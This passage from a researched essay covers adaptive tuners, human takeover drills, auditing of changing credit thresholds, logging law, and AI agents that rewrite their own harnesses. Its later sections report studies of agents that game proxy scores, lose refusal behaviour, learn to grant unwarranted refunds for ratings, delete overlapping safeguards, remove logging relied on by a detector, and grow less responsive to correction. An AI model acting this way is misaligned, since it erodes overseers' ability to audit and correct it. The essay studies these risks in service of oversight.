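| Known-good configuration | Yes, lower gains | Yes, an earlier file | None that the software could restore by itself |
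| Way to stop the tuner alone | Yes, but Adams didn't use it | Yes | Yes, for automatic removal of equipment |
| Practice | Simulators, but cockpits and procedures differed | Some exercises, but few people had emergency access | No procedure for the expired leases |
| Recovery | None | 3 hours for most traffic, 5.6 in all | 2.6 hours for the database, 14.5 in all |

A tuner that compensates well for a fault can hide it. In the MH-96, if one of the duplicate channels failed, the other increased its gain to make up the difference. Across the system's 65 flights, NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance and eight other component failures that didn't. Pilots noticed only one of the ten. A useful display would show the tuner's current setting alongside the value engineers expect in those conditions, so that an unusual amount of compensation stands out. At Cloudflare, engineers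 would probably have found the cause much sooner with a chart of errors against the version of the file in use.

An old configuration is useful for recovery only if other software can't delete or reject it. The check at AWS was meant to stop old plans from replacing new ones, but a rollback does that on purpose. Engineers need to be able to mark an old version as a deliberate choice, and the clean-up must never delete the version in use. Cloudflare (2026) has since changed its software to keep using the last good file when it can't read a new one. It also introduces most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. This slows its response to new attacks somewhat, but Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly.

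Stopping a tuner is easiest when its last good setting stays useful for a while. Cloudflare's model could have run on an old file, and at worst would have lacked the latest fine-tuning. After its outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. An X-15 pilot had less freedom, because an aircraft returning from high altitude without any stabilisation was unlikely to survive. He needed a way to stop the gain from changing while keeping the stabilising system on.

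People also need access to the controls. During Cloudflare's outage, its own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed, and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings. The company has since added backup ways to access 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Such drills also make up for some of the skill people lose when they stop setting values by hand.

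### Time to act

People can take over only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until serious harm.

For Cloudflare, the left side was about 3 + 126 + 53 minutes, or just over three hours. Its customers had already suffered serious harm by then, but the company could still restore the service. Adams had 17 seconds to stop the final oscillation, so relying on him to do it was poor design. A backup that takes over automatically, as in the Simplex architecture, would suit that stage better.

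However, almost three minutes passed between the first electrical noise and the spin. Ground control could have used that time to tell Adams to abandon the experiments and concentrate on the aircraft's attitude. After the accident, NASA installed an attitude display in the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. People overseeing very fast tuners may have to practise recognising early warnings, because they can't respond in time once control is lost.

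### Drills that would show readiness

An organisation can measure each part of the inequality in unannounced drills on a copy of its system, and should hide the cause from the people taking part. Diagnosis took about 70% of the time before Cloudflare's main recovery, so a drill that begins with "restore the old file" would have tested the easier part. A better drill would alternate good and bad files and add a misleading coincidence, such as a broken status page. Some drills should also include alarms when the tuner is working correctly, to see whether staff take over unnecessarily.

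A card issuer could rehearse a takeover on live payments by freezing its fraud cut-off for 2% of customers for a week and comparing their fraud losses and wrongly declined payments with everyone else's. If the results are similar, staff know they can safely stop the tuner for about a week in normal conditions. They could also restore the last approved configuration on a test system every month and record how often the restoration works.

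A few successful drills are weak evidence that people can take over reliably. If a team succeeds in 20 out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It would need 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. Most organisations cannot run that many full-scale exercises, but they can run short ones often and include every shift. They should publish the slowest times as well as the average, since a real failure may come when the least experienced team is on duty.

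## Can a constantly changing threshold be reconstructed and audited?

Two people apply to the same lender for the same loan on a Monday. The lender's model gives both a score of 0.62, where a higher score means a better chance of repayment. At 10 a.m. the threshold for approval is 0.60, and the first applicant gets the loan. At noon the tuner raises the threshold to 0.65, and at 2 p.m. the lender refuses the second applicant, who complains six months later.

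To answer her, the lender needs several kinds of records.

| To establish | The lender needs |
|---|---|
| Which threshold applied | Her input values and score, the versions of the model and the threshold, and the exact time |
| Why it was 0.65 | The tuner's code, its state before the change (such as running averages), the data it had seen, and any override by staff |
| Whether the change was justified | The objective and limits in force, the results of any tests, and how later loans turned out |

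A configuration file can't reliably replace a record of each decision. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), researchers audited their own software, which screens requests to AI tools for hidden malicious instructions. They found four different values for one threshold in the released code, and the value in the deployment files contradicted the records of what the software had done. A lender can avoid this problem by storing the threshold it used with every decision.

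Reconstructing a past decision also requires keeping the old model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, retrained a simple credit model on a third more data and left its cut-offs unchanged. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well but produced different outcomes for 23 of 1,937 test cases. In one case, the old version estimated the risk at 0.5580 and denied the application. The new version estimated it at 0.5488, just under the 0.55 cut-off for denial, and referred the application for review. Only the saved old version could reproduce the denial, and an explanation based on the new one would have explained a referral instead.

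### Two dates for every record

Suppose that on Monday the tuner raised the threshold to 0.65 because its data showed 40 recent loans in default. On Thursday, staff discover that a faulty data feed failed to record payments from 15 of those borrowers, and they correct the records. An auditor who later reruns Monday's update on the corrected data gets a threshold of 0.61, and may suspect that somebody changed the original threshold by hand.

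The lender can prevent this confusion by keeping two dates for each entry, the date it applies to and the date the system recorded it. Database designers call such records bitemporal. Thursday's correction then adds a second entry about Monday, with Thursday as its recording date, and leaves the original entry in place. The auditor can rerun the update on the data the system had at noon on Monday and get 0.65, then rerun it on the corrected data and get 0.61. The tuner worked as designed, but with correct data the second applicant would have got her loan.

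*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which presents software for checking AI agents' actions against company policies, draws a related distinction between re-execution and historical replay. Re-execution runs the current software on saved inputs, while historical replay reconstructs a decision under the policy version and time rules that governed the original request. The lender needs historical replay to answer the complaint, because re-execution would show only how its current software behaves.

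### What the records cost

A threshold that changes every five minutes takes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 values a year. If the lender sets separate thresholds for 1,000 customer segments, that makes about 105 million values. At eight bytes each, they take up 841 megabytes. Storing two dates and a version number with each value brings the total to about 3.4 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

The data behind the values take more space. Suppose a card issuer handles two million payments a day, stores a kilobyte about each, and has a tuner that learns from the last 90 days. Each update then uses 180 gigabytes of data. Saving a separate copy for every update would take about 19 million gigabytes a year, nearly all of it duplication. If each record has two dates, the issuer can store each payment once, using 730 gigabytes a year plus corrections, and still rebuild the data for any update.

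Recording the reasons for changes is much more demanding because it takes people's time. If an engineer spent ten minutes writing down why each of 105,120 changes was sensible, a single threshold would take 17,520 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs. People can realistically justify the tuning rule and its occasional revisions, but not each value that the rule produces. Storing more data won't reveal why the objective changed if nobody wrote down the reason.

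Some evidence is also outside the lender's control. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) audited four language models from outside providers in September 2025. A year later, three of them were no longer available under the same name or through the same service. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of such changes. A lender that rents its model may therefore be unable to replay a decision even if it keeps careful records, but it can still store the model's answers and record which version produced them.

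### Four ways to audit

An auditor can replay a sample of past decisions and report how many match the originals. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that trade, along with an explanation of every mismatch. The auditor should be able to replay the decisions from the records alone, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. If 1% of decisions can't be reproduced, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

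Random sampling is inefficient when errors cluster near a threshold. All 23 of Han's changed cases were within about 0.016 of a cut-off, and a random sample of 100 would have had a 29% chance of missing every one. An auditor should therefore also sample cases from just above and below the threshold, and from the minutes around each change.

Systems that draw on other models are hard to replay. At the social media company X, the language model Grok labels each post once, and the software stores the label for later use. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an auditor who runs the model on the same post again may get a different label. The audit also recommends that X number its public code releases to match the software it runs, so auditors can date their findings.

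A perfect match doesn't show that a decision was good. In another of Han's experiments, a small language model reproduced its decisions and its complete record for all 32 credit applications. It had approved all of them, including 12 that the earlier credit model had denied.

Running past cases through today's threshold measures how much the policy has changed since those decisions, but it can't show whether they followed the rules in force at the time. If the threshold is now 0.58, the lender would approve both of Monday's applicants, and it may want to invite the second, whom it refused, to apply again.

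The auditor can also test the tuning rule by feeding it invented data and recording how it moves the threshold. She might double the number of defaults, break a data feed, or remove all applicants from one region for a month. One set of tests can cover thousands of future thresholds as long as the rule stays the same, which makes this the most useful method for a fast tuner. But the tests cover only the conditions she thought to try, so she still needs a sample of real decisions.

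### Why an audit of one day's threshold expires

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 70 score above 0.65 and 30 score below 0.60. In group B, 40 score above 0.65, 30 score between 0.60 and 0.65, and 30 score below 0.60. With a threshold of 0.60, the lender approves 70% of each group. With a threshold of 0.65, it still approves 70% of group A but only 40% of group B. If the threshold was 0.60 at 10 a.m. and 0.65 by 2 p.m., a morning audit that correctly found equal approval rates would be out of date by the afternoon.

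She could have avoided this by checking every threshold the tuner is allowed to choose. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a general version of this check, in which the owner tells the auditor which models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would preserve the current gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions. The paper proves that an auditor with enough data can do this for any finite set of models, but not for the most flexible infinite sets. A threshold that moves between 0.50 and 0.70 in steps of 0.01 has 21 possible values, so the auditor can calculate the gap for each. If each of 1,000 segments has its own threshold, there are 21^1,000 combinations, too many to check, and she has to go back to testing the tuning rule. The applicants may also change, so she would need to repeat even a complete check of 21 thresholds.

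Comparing a system before and after its updates takes a lot of data. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits that tested an updated model and its frozen original on the same new cases. The audits measured whether updating had changed the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases the model caught. In one setting, each audit used 12,500 cases to test for a change of more than half a percentage point. The researchers ran 2,000 such audits and calculated the margin of error in two ways from the same data.

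| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The second method reached a conclusion five times as often as the first, but about 10% of its conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% of the first's. Of the 43 errors, 13 were findings that updating had narrowed the gap. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing the decision margin before looking at the results. They also want auditors to report each group's results separately, because a gap can narrow when the better-treated group does worse.

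Audits of real systems also go out of date. At a public employment agency, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points over five years, while overall shortlisting declined. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) therefore recommends continuous evaluation alongside periodic independent audits.

In Facchini's study, language models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly in the one model still available. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth and its preference for French names had disappeared, although neither change was significant on its own in the strictest test. But all 16 test runs, across five providers, favoured elite universities, so the presence of that bias was a much more durable finding than its size in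 any one model. Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models and repeating an audit whenever the model changes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that certificates lose their status automatically after a material change. If every new threshold counted as material, the certificate for a system that retunes every five minutes would lapse at the first retuning. If the certificate instead covered the tuning rule and its limits, it could last until someone changed either, or until the data moved outside the conditions the auditor had tested.

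### Logging and explanation duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. Software that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the duty will apply to the lender from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

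appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, may fill that gap, but its publication is listed for May 2027. Until then, a lender could plausibly log every decision but not the tuner's state, and the log would show that the threshold was 0.65 but not why.

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The assessment company later gave her information that indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. He also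 wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as a minimum, but it held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

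The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation based on today's threshold. But the suggested explanation works badly for the applicant refused at 2 p.m. The lender could truthfully tell her which changes in her finances would have raised her score to 0.65, without mentioning that somebody with her actual score got a loan four hours earlier. The expert's check would also fail if the scoring rule changed every night, because only scores from the same day would come from the same rule.

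American law has a similar gap. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and under Regulation B, which implements the Act, failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason. The lender might therefore cite high debts and a short credit history, which could be accurate but apply equally to the person it approved that morning.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, explained how they applied to algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and a second circular in 2023 covered lenders' use of standard forms to give their reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The Act and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons, but lenders now have less official guidance on how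 to do so.

Rules for trading algorithms come closer to covering the change itself. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to record when they made each material change to their trading software, who made and approved it, and what it was. This works well for a new tuning rule, but when the software recalibrates a parameter by itself, the firm first has to decide whether the recalibration is a material change, and there may be no person to name. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes a fuller record that would link each order to its inputs and their sources, the model version and settings, any human approval or override, and the confirmed trade.

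### The dispute over replicating margin

Clearing houses and their users disagree about how much information it takes to reconstruct a margin requirement. In June 2026, ISDA asked international standard-setters for simulators that replay crises day by day, warning that most existing stress scenarios jump from calm to crisis in one step. The two approaches can produce margin increases that differ by a factor of two to three.

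For example, suppose a simplified clearing house sets margin at the fifth-largest daily loss of the past 500 days, which is 3%, and the four larger losses range from 3.1% to 4%. Prices then fall by 6% a day for five days, or about 27% in all. The fifth-largest loss is now 6%, so margin doubles. If a simulator treats the whole fall as a single day's loss, it adds only one large loss, and margin rises to just 3.1%.

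The error can also go the other way. Under the RiskMetrics formula used earlier, the single large fall would raise estimated volatility from 1% to 6.6%, while the five smaller falls would raise it to only 3.2%. A user therefore can't correct the error in a one-step simulation without knowing how the model works.

The standard-setters' draft describes a simulator as one effective way to support replicability. ISDA objects that a simulator reproduces the model's output without explaining how the model produces it. A simulator is also a weak check on past margin calls, because a mistake in the clearing house's model would probably appear in its simulator too.

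CCP Global, the clearing houses' association, said in its response to the same consultation that some of the charges clearing houses add to the model's figure can't be meaningfully simulated. These charges may depend on staff discretion or on one member's particular risks. The thresholds that trigger them can differ between members and change over time, so the association thinks publishing general figures would be of little use. It also points out that each member already receives a detailed breakdown of its own margin.

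This is a good argument against publishing one set of thresholds for everyone, but a weak one against giving each member its own thresholds and the dates they applied. A member can see what it owes today from a breakdown, but it needs the thresholds to work out what would have increased the bill. Clearing houses may reasonably worry that members would arrange their positions to stay just below a known threshold. In that case, a regulator could replay a sample of margin calls using the confidential details, much as the Court of Justice would have a regulator or judge examine a credit company's trade secrets.

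## What remains fixed when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions?

An auditor who can't check every threshold a tuner might choose can test the tuning rule instead, as long as the rule stays the same. Some AI agents now change the rule too. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. The agent can rewrite the harness files much as a programmer would, while the model stays the same.

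In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) explains that the harness code controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, what it keeps when a conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might have a prompt that allows refunds of up to $50, a tool that issues the money, a memory that holds notes on earlier customers, and code that stops it after 15 steps. If the agent changes $50 to $200, it has moved a threshold, but if it rewrites the code that decides which edits to try, it has changed the tuning rule.

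### Rewriting prompts

GEPA and Agentic Context Engineering, two methods from 2025, automatically improve the text a model reads. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran GEPA in a three-step loop on an assistant that logs in to apps such as Gmail and Amazon for its user.

1. A language model rewrites part of the harness's text.
2. GEPA runs the old and new versions on four tasks and keeps the new one if it completes more of them.
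3. After many rounds, GEPA returns the version that scores best on 27 validation tasks.

Over three runs, GEPA tested 181 valid rewrites and kept 33. Scores on the validation tasks rose by up to 22 percentage points, but the final versions completed 35–45% of fresh tasks, compared with 40% for the original. On a test of only four tasks, a new version will beat an equally good old one 36% of the time, assuming each has a 40% chance of completing any task and their results are independent. Three runs in one setting are weak evidence about how GEPA performs elsewhere, but they show that a loop like this can easily accept changes that don't help.

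### Rewriting code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM, 2025) lets a coding agent edit all of its own code. It is partly named after a 2003 proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM tests its changes instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, describes this loop of editing and testing.

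1. The system scores a first agent on programming tasks and stores it in an archive.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. A fixed procedure shows a language model the parent's code and a record of its work, and asks for one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
5. The system scores the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs.

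An agent solves a task if its code passes every test in a set that people wrote. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 14% to 38% on the training tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

The DGM can't edit the procedure in step 3, which its designers wrote specifically for coding. The loop also depends on the fact that getting better at programming makes an agent better at reprogramming itself, which getting better at a task like writing poetry would not do.

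### Rewriting the procedure that makes the changes

Hyperagents, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, removes the fixed procedure. Each agent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of past results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Each new agent produces the next version using its own meta agent, which may differ from the first.

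Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two different jobs. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on test tasks after 100 rounds.

| System | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
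| First agent, before any changes | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for coding | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM, adapted to these jobs by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every change | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, full version | 71% | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero at judging papers because its answers were in the wrong format. A version that accepted 99% of papers got 49% right, so the real gain is about 20 points over guessing. The full version's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. Letting the agent edit its own tuning rule therefore worked about as well as having engineers adapt it, and still saved substantial human work. On Polyglot, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, close to the DGM's result.

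The evolved tuning rules also worked on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. An evolved meta agent paired with the original task agent raised grading accuracy from 0% to 62% in 50 rounds, while the original meta agent produced no improvement. The evolved meta agents had added tools for themselves, such as a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

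### What people still controlled

Zhang and colleagues state which parts the agent could edit in their main experiments.

| Part of the system | Could the agent edit it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, memory and error handling | Yes |
| Number and order of calls to the language model | Yes, within a time limit for each round |
| Meta agent | Yes |
| Language model | No |
| Tasks and evaluation protocol | No |
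| Parent selection | No |
| Number of rounds | No |
| Sandbox, which restricts files, computing power and internet access | No |

People therefore still set the objective and the outer limits, but no longer set the tuning rule. They kept the evaluation fixed partly to stop the agent from gaming it. An agent that can't edit the scoring code can't award itself full marks, but it can still find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, as with any proxy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks doesn't prevent this during training.

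Parent selection gives people another kind of influence, because it determines which agents the system develops further. The researchers gave each agent the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of children),

where m is the average of the three best scores. Suppose those scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.7 and has four children gets a weight of 0.15, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.27. The weaker agent is almost twice as likely to become a parent. By changing this formula, people could make the search more adventurous or more cautious without touching any agent's code.

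In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also let the newest agent rewrite the method for selecting parents, which began as random choice. In every run, agents soon replaced it with variants of a well-known strategy that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average test score across the two jobs was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 when agents could edit the method, and 0.532 with the researchers' own formula. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant. In this case, people could keep control of parent selection without any measurable loss in score.

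### An overseer for every overseer

Zhang and colleagues made the meta agent editable because a fixed one limits how far a system can improve. They considered adding another system above it to improve it, but this "merely shifts the issue upward", since the new top level would also be fixed and would need another level above it, without end. They instead let one level edit itself.

That argument is about performance, but oversight leads to a similar regress. If software reviews an agent's edits, somebody has to check the reviewer, and a second reviewer would need checking too. Letting the agent edit its own reviewer would end the regress, but the review would no longer constrain the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a gate for self-edits works only if the agent cannot freely change it, for example because the gate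 is in protected hardware or an external approval system.

In practice, people end the regress by choosing a level and keeping it fixed. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has such a boundary, even if only its hardware and objective are fixed. A fixed top level rules out unlimited improvement, but it helps an overseer. It also doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. A program that counts passed tests or blocks internet access can be short enough for a person to check, like the simple backup controllers in industrial systems. However, the boundary may move. Zhang and colleagues name the evaluation protocol, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as parts that future systems could modify.

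### Does self-editing weaken safety behaviour?

A fixed evaluation protects only what it measures, and most of these loops measure task success. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to safety while agents improve themselves. It calls self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

In one test, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software problems and saved lessons from its work. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the lessons in its prompt. In another test, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent follows to answer programming questions. The researchers then compared the first arrangement with the best one.

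| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After | After adding a written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Order of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the first case, the agent was reminded to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. In the second, the agent was reminded to consider safety when combining answers. Both reminders helped, but neither came close to restoring the original behaviour.

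AFlow's final arrangement produces three answers and picks one. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. The arrangement looks harmless, and an engineer reading it would probably not have predicted this problem.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A monthly review could miss a change this sudden.

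The evidence on tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. They did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so we can't tell whether saving and reusing tools raised the unsafe rate.

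*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that the content of an agent's memories affects its safety, beyond any distraction from safety training that a long prompt might cause. Agents whose memories contained only refusals were the hardest to lead into harmful acts, though they completed fewer ordinary tasks. Memories of carrying out requests weakened safety. A loop that keeps whatever raises task success will therefore tend to discard the safer memories.

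### Safeguards that overlap

So and colleagues studied a failure that ordinary safety tests can miss. Their assistant kept notes containing several people's passwords, and it had four rules to keep it from using the wrong person's account. One rule required each password to be labelled with its owner, and another required the assistant to check a noted password against the user's own. With the main model, either of these two rules alone was enough to prevent this.

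If two rules prevent the same misuse and the agent deletes one, the other still prevents it, so a test finds almost no new harm and the edit passes or fails on task success alone. If misuse occurs in at most 5% of risky tasks after the deletion, a check of four such tasks has at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4) of detecting any misuse. The loop can keep deleting overlapping rules until only one is left.

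The researchers ran eight rounds, proposing to delete a rule in each, and compared tests for accepting the deletion. They then gave the final harnesses to a weaker model. A loop counted as having lost protection if misuse with the main model rose above 5%.

| The loop accepts an edit if | Loops that lost protection | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| The new version completes more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
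| It also causes no new misuse in the same batch | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| It completes more tasks and passes 120 extra misuse tests | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| It completes more tasks and stays safe if any one remaining rule is removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| The gain in tasks completed is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

Deleting a rule barely affected task success, so the significance test rejected nearly all the deletions and did best here. It also rejected most edits that would have helped, accepting a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time.

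Protection fails when a safeguard gets in the way of the work. In a second simulation, one rule told the agent to ask an owner before deleting data, and owners sometimes didn't reply. When the rule reduced task success by 15 points, loops that tested each edit on 20 tasks kept all six harnesses protected, while loops that used 40 tasks lost protection in all six. The larger test was better at detecting that the agent completed more tasks without the safeguard. A company that responds to concerns about self-editing by testing task performance more thoroughly could therefore make the problem worse.

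So and colleagues also tried preventing the agent from editing the safety text. In four loops where a language model freely rewrote the rest of the harness, all the safety rules remained, task success was high, and misuse with the weaker model was 1.9%. In the GEPA runs, the password rules also stayed the same word for word, but the text around them changed. Two of the three final versions included an instruction to log in with whatever password was in the note. The main model still followed the rules, but the weaker one misused passwords in 7 of 80 runs, compared with none of 80 with the original version.

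The researchers planted most of the deletions themselves, so these figures don't show how often agents lose their safeguards in actual use. The weaker model also completed only about 5% of ordinary tasks, and the difference between loops was small with two stronger models. A company that switches to a cheaper model without repeating its safety tests would take the larger risk.

### Reading the edits

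People who favour editable harnesses reply that prompts and code are much easier to inspect than the billions of numbers inside a model. An engineer can compare two versions line by line and see that the refund limit went from $50 to $200. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that harness changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than model changes.

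Xu's experiment gives an idea of how much code a person would have to review. In each of five rounds, a model worked on 60 tasks and then edited the harness that was running it. The harness grew from 49 lines of code to between 221 and 1,086, depending on the model. Xu capped the new lines at 500 in the first round, falling to 100 in the last, or 1,500 in all. If an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour, that would take at most seven and a half hours, which is manageable before a release. But if an agent in use added 100 lines every hour, each day's edits would take 12 hours to review.

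Predicting what an edit will do is harder than reading it. In a later stage of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of older tasks impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38. The system had rerun 20 old tasks to prevent such damage, but none belonged to that category. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repeatedly cut the amount of conversation the harness retained, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. This deleted users' requests, so the agent kept searching for information it had already received. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and cut the history further. Its average score ended at 37%, down from 46% with the original 49 lines.

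Xu's system accepted any new version that ran, without comparing scores, so a simple test would have caught Luna's decline. Reading and testing catch different mistakes, so an organisation needs both.

Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and having people review the evolved code before use. According to So and colleagues, the DGM once removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on. It could not have removed a log kept outside the harness by the sandbox. For safety rules that have to be in the prompt, the nearest equivalent is to restore the approved text after every edit and retest the whole harness.

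Reversing an edit can also be harder than it looks. Suppose the refund agent works for a week with the $200 limit and saves notes about satisfied customers. Restoring the old prompt leaves those notes in place. *Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes measuring what remains:

remaining drift = drift after restoring the prompt / drift with the edited prompt and new memories.

Drift is how far the agent's answers have moved from the original ones. If restoring the prompt reduces drift from 0.20 to 0.08, 40% of the change remains. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a claim of recovery needs a working rollback and tests for leftover effects, as well as a check that the agent behaves normally again.

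### Testing whether people can still correct the agent

In a June 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that even thorough tests of current behaviour can miss the most important change. They say a system that alters how it learns may stop responding to correction. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and human feedback, and gradually gives the feedback less weight because this raises its rewards. It could pass every safety test today yet barely react next month when people tell it the rules have changed, even if it has no wish to resist them.

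Their own experiment provides little support. They trained a small classifier past a set limit and then gave it a fixed set of corrections. Its accuracy before correction hardly changed, but the benefit of the corrections fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points, and the spread in the results was several times larger than that difference.

The argument applies most directly to systems that retrain their own models. In Hyperagents and Xu's experiment, the model is frozen, so people can always discard the harness and start again from the original. Until they do, a harness can still block correction. Luna's edits deleted what users had said, and an instruction to stop issuing refunds could disappear the same way.

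Wang and colleagues propose giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour also changes in new cases. Researchers could run this test on agents that edit their own harnesses, starting many runs from the same harness and dividing them at random into three groups. Agents in the first group could edit everything in the harness. Agents in the second could edit everything except the safety text. The third group would have the same restriction, plus safeguards outside the harness and an engineer who reviews each version before release.

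After every ten rounds, other staff would give copies of each agent new instructions, such as a lower refund limit, and check whether the copies applied them to customers the agent hadn't seen. About 200 instructions per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in compliance from 90% to 80%. The researchers would also need several runs per group, because versions from the same run share flaws. They should repeat the safety tests with a different model, with one safeguard removed, and after a rollback. Another group of agents, with equally long but irrelevant text in their prompts, would show how much of any decline comes from prompt length alone.

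If the first group stayed as safe and as easy to correct as the third, a fixed model, evaluation and sandbox would probably be enough for this kind of agent. If the second group matched the third, freezing the safety text would provide most of the protection, and companies could save the engineers' time. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve safety. If safety declined in every group except the third, that would suggest such a loop can't preserve it with current methods.
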